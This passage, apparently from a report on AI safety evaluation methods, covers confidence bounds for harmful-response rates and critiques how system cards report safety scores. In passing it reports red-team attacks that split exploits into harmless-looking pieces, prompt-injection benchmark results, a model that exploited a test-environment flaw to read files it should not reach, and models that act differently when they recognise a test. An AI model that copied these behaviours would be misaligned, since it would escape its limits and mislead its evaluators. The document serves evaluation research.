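Nazeri and colleagues use ordinary sampling to compute upper bounds on the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful response, but they also compute lower bounds that hold with certainty. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree with a known probability on each branch. Their algorithm searches the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. Once a partial response is harmful, the algorithm counts every continuation as harmful and adds the branch's probability to a running total. Unsearched branches can only add to the true probability, so the total never exceeds it.

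In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and the search was limited to 1,000 tokens. The best lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was about six in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response and gave an upper bound of 4.9%. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which are almost five orders of magnitude apart.

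If a developer had set a limit of one in ten million for that prompt, the lower bound would prove that the model exceeds it. It could not show that the model stays within any limit, because the unexplored branches might contain many more harmful responses. For a similar question put to Phi-4, the lower bound was about two in 100 trillion and the upper bound was 26%. Because they found harmful responses, Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the model cannot be certified as safe, but that follows only if the limit is zero.

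The certainty of these estimates also depends on the grader. In the explosives tests, the grader counted a response as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, so it would also have counted a refusal that named a chemical on the list.

In principle, the same tree gives an upper bound on the probability of a harmful response that holds with certainty. Evaluators could add up the probabilities of all the complete harmless responses they find and subtract the total from 100%. But if each token of a 100-token response has a 90% probability, the whole response has a probability of only 0.003%. Even 1,000 such responses would lower the upper bound by less than three percentage points.

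### Attaching a guaranteed upper bound to importance sampling

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) provide an upper bound on the failure rate, with a known confidence level, in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They test vehicles in simulation, aiming to show that a car or drone rarely breaks a safety rule when it starts from an approved range of conditions. DNV, an assurance company that employs one of the researchers, explains the method to a general audience in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

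Evaluators first search for the region where failures seem likely, using a statistical model to suggest informative test points. They then draw a share α of the final trials from that region and the rest from normal operating conditions. Every condition is at least 1 − α times as likely in this mixture as in normal operation, so no importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

With a known maximum weight, an existing inequality for averages gives an upper bound on the failure rate. For N independent trials and a permitted error β, the bound is

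estimate + √(2V × ln(2/β)/N) + 7 × ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)) × 1/(1 − α).

The estimate is the usual one from importance sampling. V is the variance of the trial results, where a safe trial counts as zero and a failure counts as its weight. The bound is still valid if the evaluators chose a poor region, but it will be higher.

Dietrich and colleagues simulated a drone test with one million trials and a permitted error of one in a million. Their method gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from direct sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%. DNV concludes that the method gives tighter bounds than standard testing when failures are rare. However, failures were not rare in this test, since more than one trial in 100 would fail under normal conditions.

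When no trial fails, this bound is looser than the one from direct sampling. Its first two terms are zero, but at 95% confidence the last term is at least 8.6/N, compared with 3.0/N for the rule of three. If half the trials come from the targeted region, the last term is 17.2/N. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would therefore take more than 8.6 million trials without a failure, almost three times as many as direct sampling needs.

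The bound improves on direct sampling only when there are many failures. Suppose the prompt with harmful answers A and B has a true failure rate of 0.01%, and evaluators apply the method to it, taking half the responses from the balanced alteration. The table shows typical 95% upper bounds.

| Responses | Importance sampling | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.027% | 0.017% |
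| 1,000,000 | 0.0118% | 0.0118% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0102% | 0.0105% |

After 1,000 responses, the estimate is within about 20% of the true failure rate in 95% of tests. But the guaranteed bound takes a million responses to become as tight as the one from direct sampling, and by then direct sampling alone finds about 100 failures.

A sharper inequality could narrow this gap, but only up to a limit. If the altered model never produces the failures that matter, they can appear only in the share 1 − α of responses that come from the original model, so a test with no observed failures is compatible with a failure rate of about 3/((1 − α)N). No valid method can put the upper bound below this rate after such a test without an assumption about which failures the altered model produces.

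One sufficient assumption is that the altered model is at least 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each possible harmful response. The original's failure rate is then at most a thousandth of the altered model's, so 2,995 clean responses from the altered model would show that the original's rate is below one in a million. This assumption resembles the one that no kind of prompt is more than five times as common in real use as in the test, but it is probably even harder to justify, because evaluators can compute weights only for responses they have seen.

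To use the bound of Dietrich and colleagues on a language model, evaluators have to choose between the original and altered models once, at the start of each response. If they instead mix the two equally at every token, as the steering method allows, the weight of a 100-token response is only guaranteed to be at most 2^100. They also need to draw a new prompt from the attack population for every trial, or the bound covers only the prompts they used.

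### Giving such a category its share of the error

The table shows which of these methods give an upper bound that can enter a joint statement.

| Method | Result | Can it support a joint claim of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling by steering (Angell and colleagues) or training (Yang and colleagues) | Estimate for one prompt | No |
| Splitting with a learned score (Wang and colleagues) | Estimate and a lower bound | No |
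| Biased rewriting (Dorman and colleagues) | Estimate with an approximate interval | No, because the interval's reliability is unknown |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Forecast for many prompts | No |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Certain lower bound for one prompt | No, but it can prove that a prompt breaks a limit |
| Importance sampling with limited weights (Dietrich and colleagues) | Upper bound at a chosen confidence level | Yes |

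Suppose the evaluators in the running example use the last method for weapons, with a million trials and the same estimate and variance as in the example with answers A and B. The other eleven categories have 300 clean prompts each. If a Bonferroni statement splits the error equally among the twelve categories, β is 0.05/12 for each, and the weapons bound rises from 0.0118% to 0.0130%. The evaluators can then state with 95% joint confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0130% for weapons and 1.81% for each of the other categories.

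When a model must pass every category, testers do not need to divide the 5% error allowance among the categories. If the failure rate limit is 0.012% for weapons and 1% for the other categories, they can use the full 5% for each category, and the model passes.

Evaluators cannot assign an estimate a share of the permitted error, because nobody knows how often it is too low. The chance that at least one of the eleven Bonferroni bounds is wrong is at most 4.6%. If the twelfth figure, for weapons, were an estimate that is too low 34% of the time, as in the tests by Jones and colleagues, the chance of at least one wrong figure among the twelve could be as high as 39%. Evaluators can still publish the estimate beside the joint statement and use it to decide which categories need more direct testing.

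If evaluators plan to compute both a direct-sampling bound and an importance-sampling bound for the weapons category and publish the lower one, each bound has to use half of the category's share of the total allowed error probability.

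## What published evaluations report and what their numbers support

To compute a bound for every category, a reader needs the number of trials and the number of failures in each. Developers often publish only a percentage. Two recent examples are the system cards, or safety reports, that came out in September 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both contain good statistical practice, but neither combines its categories into a statement with a joint confidence level. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to the first model in November.)

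### Perfect scores without a margin

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 attaches a ± margin to many of its safety scores. In one test without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 harmful prompts about elections, ±0.66 percentage points, which means it failed once. The margin is consistent with the normal approximation, under which one failure in 300 would pass a 1% limit on the failure rate. It should not pass, because the exact one-sided upper bound is 1.57%.

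Two older models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, responded harmlessly to all 300 prompts. Each score of 100% is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.99%, even though it has no margin of error. The new model's extra failure is also no evidence that it is worse than Fable 5. If the two were equally safe and had one failure between them, the new model would have that failure half the time.

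For child safety, self-harm and disordered eating, the tables give percentages and margins but no number of prompts. A reader can often work out roughly how many there were. If m is an ordinary 95% margin and f is the failure rate, the number of independent trials is about

1.96² × f × (1 − f)/m².

In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time, ±14 points. That margin of error implies a test of about 47 conversations, although rounding allows anything from 44 to 51. All the Fable and Mythos models' scores on this test are multiples of 2%, so it probably used 50 conversations.

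With its system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94%, which would be three failures in 50 conversations and an upper bound of 14.8% on the failure rate. Fable 5 scored 100%, again reported without a margin of error. With no failures in 50 conversations, the upper bound is 5.8%, so even a perfect score is consistent with a failure in about one conversation in 17.

The same calculation gives an estimate of about 150 conversations in the child safety test. Fable 5.1 scored 100% on that test with its system prompt, which puts an upper bound of about 2% on its failure rate. In the test of single child safety requests, the margin implies about 1,700 responses, and no failures in that many would give a bound of 0.18%. But those responses cover seven languages. If they came from about 240 requests, each in seven translations that always succeed or fail together, the bound would be 1.2%.

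These reconstructions assume 95% margins, but the tables don't specify the confidence level. If Anthropic has already widened the margins to allow for similar prompts, the formula gives the effective number of independent trials, which is the number to use in the bound. Readers wouldn't have to reconstruct the counts if developers published them.

### Turning one card into a joint statement

The card reports separate results for single harmful requests in four categories: child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and elections. A reader can apply the highest of the four bounds to every category if they would have done so whatever the results. Without a system prompt, disordered eating has the highest failure rate, at 4.31%, and its bound is about 5.2%. With the system prompt, the highest bound falls to about 1%. The reader can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate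 for the version on Anthropic's website is at most about 1% in all four categories, if the reconstructed counts are right, the prompts are independent and the grader misses no failures.

The results for long conversations support a much weaker joint statement. For tests run with the system prompt, the card gives separate scores for child safety (100%), self-harm (94%) and elections (88%). The highest upper bound on the failure rate is about 18%, for elections. Anthropic warns against comparing these scores across categories because each has its own grading rules. The joint statement is still valid, since it only requires each category to have a clear rule, but a failure on elections may be more or less serious than one on self-harm.

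Neither statement covers illegal substances, the category where one would be most useful. In its main test, Anthropic pools single requests from 16 policy areas and reports that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without a system prompt, almost two points lower than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the decline to requests about illegal substances but does not report the failure rate for that area. If all 16 areas had equally many prompts, an average failure rate of 5.33% could mean 5.33% in each area, or 85% in one and zero in the rest. The actual rates must be much closer to the first case, but readers would need a table with all 16 counts to know how close.

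A single category can also change between models without attracting much attention. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its election results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". Drug regulators don't accept a difference within the margin of error as evidence that a new treatment is no worse. To claim that the model is no worse, Anthropic would need a non-inferiority margin.

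### Thousands of attempts on a few scenarios

Anthropic often publishes full counts for its tests of AI agents. On the Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, one of 1,653 runs failed when an older model answered in place of Fable 5.1, and four of 5,471 failed when Fable 5.1 answered itself. If all the runs were independent, the upper bounds on the failure rates would be 0.29% and 0.17%, and the bound for the combined system, with five failures in 7,124 runs, would be 0.15%.

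Those runs come from only 37 scenarios, an average of about 190 each. If the runs are spread evenly across scenarios, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between runs in the same scenario gives a design effect of about 10.6 and raises the bound for the combined system to about 0.6%.

Anthropic reports both attempts and scenarios for its own tests, which shows the difference between them more directly. The table adds upper bounds to three of the results.

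| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Bound per attempt, if independent | Scenarios with a success | Bound per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use, strongest safeguards on | 0 of 1,100 | 0.27% | 0 of 110 | 2.7% |
| Computer use, no dedicated defences | 2 of 2,800 | 0.22% | 2 of 14 | 39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself | 0 of 2,826 | 0.11% | 0 of at most 40 | 7.2% or more |

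The scenario bound is an upper limit on the chance that the attacker breaks a new scenario of the same kind, given the same number of tries. The computer-use bound is so high because the test had just 14 scenarios, and only adding scenarios would lower it much.

The coding result has the lowest bound per attempt, but it needs the most careful interpretation. Anthropic's classifiers sent about 64% of the requests to the older model, and every successful attack came from that model's answers. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests, which the classifiers had not flagged. The 0.11% bound therefore applies only to attacks that got past the classifiers, and Fable 5.1 might do worse on the requests that went to the older model.

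In the computer-use test, two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic's card appropriately describes this difference as indistinguishable from noise. It also discloses an error that Gray Swan found in earlier evaluations, where runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering. Without that correction, readers would have taken those results, even if correctly calculated, to describe the model without reasoning.

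### Hours of red-teaming and no confirmed break

Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent over 6,700. Anthropic reports that neither obtained a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Each adaptive campaign is closer to one trial than to thousands of independent ones, so it would be misleading to apply the rule of three to 6,500 clean requests and report a 95% upper bound of 0.05%. Counted as two trials, the clean campaigns give a 95% upper bound of 78% on the chance that the next one succeeds. That bound is too wide to be of much use, and readers can learn more from the hours spent, the testers' skills and the methods they tried.

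Whether the Trajectory Labs campaign found any failures depends on how a failure is defined. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into harmless-looking pieces that the policy also permits. Four of these ten sessions ended with a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic counts none of the four as an exploit by Fable 5.1 alone, and it expects that weaker models could do as much without help. A reader concerned with what an attacker can achieve using every available tool might count all four as failures.

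Gray Swan's automated attacker also questioned the model about 100 harmful topics and 100 dual-use topics, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. It obtained useful information on two of the dual-use topics and none of the harmful ones. With no failures in 100 independent harmful topics, the model could still help this attacker with up to 3.0% of such topics.

An evaluation that records no failures may also have missed some. Another outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test, a failure nobody had counted. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, but it shows why reports should include grader sensitivity even when the grader is a team of experts.

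Anthropic says some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations, and it regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

### What a score of 1.000 can hide

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results from a standard test with eight categories. The system scored 1.000 in six, including hate, violent wrongdoing and self-harm, and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two. The table does not include the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for these scores.

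A score of 1.000 could come from 20 safe responses to 20 prompts, which puts an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, or from 20,000 safe responses to 20,000 prompts, which lowers the bound to 0.015%. Because OpenAI rounded scores to three decimals, a category with more than 2,000 prompts would also score 1.000 with one failure.

The card does give counts for a few manual tests. The system passed all eight tasks in which it might have shared sensitive data by mistake, and all ten in which it had to refuse to make an important decision from personal data. The upper bounds on its failure rates are 31% and 26%, respectively. An agent that leaked data in 10% of such tasks would pass all eight 43% of the time.

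OpenAI considered the standard test too easy to be useful and ran a harder one based on real conversations. For sexual content involving minors, the score was 1.000 on the standard test and 0.854 on the harder one. For requests that reveal an intention to self-harm, the scores were 1.000 and 0.908. Adding more prompts to the standard test, even a million, could not have revealed these differences.

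In the 2025 card, OpenAI also warns that its intervals for tests of ability can be too narrow when the score is near 0% or 100%. It computed them by the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed results to see how much the score varies. After a test with no failures, every sample consists only of successes, so the interval has zero width.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's results on fixed sets of jailbreaks with margins labeled as 95% confidence intervals. The jailbreaks concern biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. If each area has its own valid two-sided interval, the lower end of each interval has a 2.5% chance of overstating the model's safety. The lowest of the three lower ends is therefore a lower bound on safety in the worst area, with 97.5% confidence. Adding the three error chances, as in the Bonferroni correction, gives at least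 92.5% confidence that all three lower ends hold together.

A score just below 100% can imply a minimum number of trials. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. If this is a plain proportion, the test had at least one failure and at least about 6,700 trials, because one failure in a smaller test would round to 99.98% or less. One failure in 10,000 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.047% on the failure rate.

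Other results can't be interpreted from the number of tasks alone, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how many flags were raised. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra had five flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had ten, a difference at least this large in Astra's favour would occur about 15% of the time even if the models were equally safe. If the counts were 50 and 100, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

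OpenAI comes closest to a joint claim when it states that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations. That claim would also need a margin for every category, but OpenAI gives none, even for the decline on hateful requests with images.

OpenAI deserves credit for updating the card after publication. Six days later, it added its caveat about the absence of observed failures and told readers to weigh that absence against the remaining failures and the limits of its monitoring. Later that month, it corrected health results from a misconfigured test. Such a log is becoming more important because models change often, and a result for one version is only indirect evidence about the next. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates to two other GPT-6 models.

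### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate converts failure rates into five grades, four of which compare a system with a reference system. A system is graded "Poor" if its failure rate is more than three times the reference's, "Fair" if it is 1.5 to three times, "Good" if it is half to 1.5 times, and "Very Good" if it is less than half. The fifth grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, a failure rate of 0.1%.

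The top grade depends on the observed rate, so earning it doesn't establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold. Over 12,000 independent prompts, a system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would fail 12 times on average. It would qualify, with 12 or fewer failures, 58% of the time. A system at 0.15% would still qualify 9% of the time. After 12 failures, the 95% upper bound on the average rate is 0.16%.

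To support the 0.1% threshold with 95% confidence, MLCommons would have to limit the top grade to systems with at most six failures. With six failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.099%. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would then receive the top grade only 4.6% of the time.

Six failures would support a claim only about the average failure rate across hazards. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.30% even if it has no failures, which is three times the 0.1% threshold. If all six failures fell in one hazard, the upper bound for that hazard would be 1.2%. Showing that every hazard is below 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts per hazard with no failures, or almost 36,000 in total, before allowing for similar prompts and mistakes by the grading models.

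### What official guidance requires

Official guidance calls for developers to address uncertainty but lets them choose the method. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, recommends performance assessments "with associated measures of uncertainty". The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluations with internal validity (the test measures what it is meant to measure), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. It lets developers express risk estimates in numbers or words. Anthropic lists the code among the regimes its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

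Neither document prescribes a confidence level for a set of hazard categories or a way to combine the categories. A developer could follow both documents and still publish twelve percentages without a statement of joint confidence.

A confidence level would not be enough if the limit were unknown. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its newest model falls short of the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Unless a developer states that number before testing, readers cannot tell whether the result met a fixed standard or the standard was changed to fit the result. Following Kaur's advice to register limits and decision rules in advance would settle this.

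### Do such numbers give false precision?

A critic could object that upper bounds make a bad test look scientific. If the prompts do not resemble real attacks, the difference between 0.99% and 1.57% is trivial compared with the error from using the wrong prompts. The two ChatGPT agent tests support this objection, because the agent's scores differ by almost 15 percentage points in a category where it scored perfectly on the easier test.

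The problem gets worse when models can tell they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

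Suppose the same happened in 43% of the 300 prompts for one category in the running example. If only the other 171 responses show how the model behaves in real use, the upper bound rises from 0.99% to 1.7%. Even that is optimistic, because a model might recognise a test most easily when the request is most harmful, and the responses to those requests would then be missing from the 171.

A bound covers only sampling error, and more prompts of the same kind soon stop being worth running. Once the bound is around 1%, a developer will usually learn more from a new attacker or a sample of real misuse than from another thousand prompts. Evaluators need a figure like 0.994% to decide whether a result meets a 1% limit, but "about 1%" is enough for most readers, and extra decimals suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

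Omitting the bound would not make readers more cautious, because most reports would then give only a score of 100%, which looks more precise than any interval and can lead readers to assume that the model never fails. A bound at least shows the minimum uncertainty readers should have. For eight tasks with no failures, it shows that the test was too small to support much confidence, even if the tasks were perfectly representative. The best protection against false precision is to state the attack population in the same sentence as the number, and to give no bound when testers chose attacks by instinct and no one can describe what they sampled.

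### A reporting template

Developers could fit the information that readers need for a joint claim on one page.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, settings, system prompt and safeguards |
| Trial and failure | What counts as one trial, and the rule that makes it a failure |
| Attack population | Where the attacks came from, how testers selected them, and which models people first used them against |
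| Categories and limits | The full list, each limit, and the date when evaluators fixed them |
| Counts | Trials, separate templates or scenarios, and failures in every category, including the clean ones |
| Grader | Its sensitivity in each category, how evaluators measured it, and how many responses it could not assess |
| Testing history | Earlier versions tested, reused prompts, and the rule for stopping |
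| Claim | The exact joint statement, the method, the confidence level, and whether the bounds are one-sided |
| Exclusions | Hazards, attackers and uses that the test does not cover |

Test designers often omit the last item, as Yu and colleagues found in their review of benchmarks.

For the running example, assuming a plan like the one described earlier, the evaluators could write:

> "We drew 300 prompts at random for each of 12 hazard categories from a named collection of attacks, and sent each prompt once, in a new conversation, to the release version of the model with its usual safeguards. The grader found no failures in the 3,600 responses. Before testing, we had decided to accept the model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate was below 1% in every category. Each bound is 0.99%, so the model passes. We are 95% confident that the failure rate in the worst category,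 and therefore in all twelve, is at most 0.99% for attacks from this collection. Because every category must pass, the number of categories requires no correction. The 0.99% figure assumes that the prompts are independent, that the grader detects every failure, and that this is the first version we tested. If the prompts were ten variants each of 30 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, and the grader detected only 80% of failures, the bound would be about 2.4% and the model would not pass. The 95% describes the reliability of our method, not the probability that the model is safe. The result does not cover other kinds of attack, attackers who try repeatedly, hazards outside the twelve categories, or later versions of the model."
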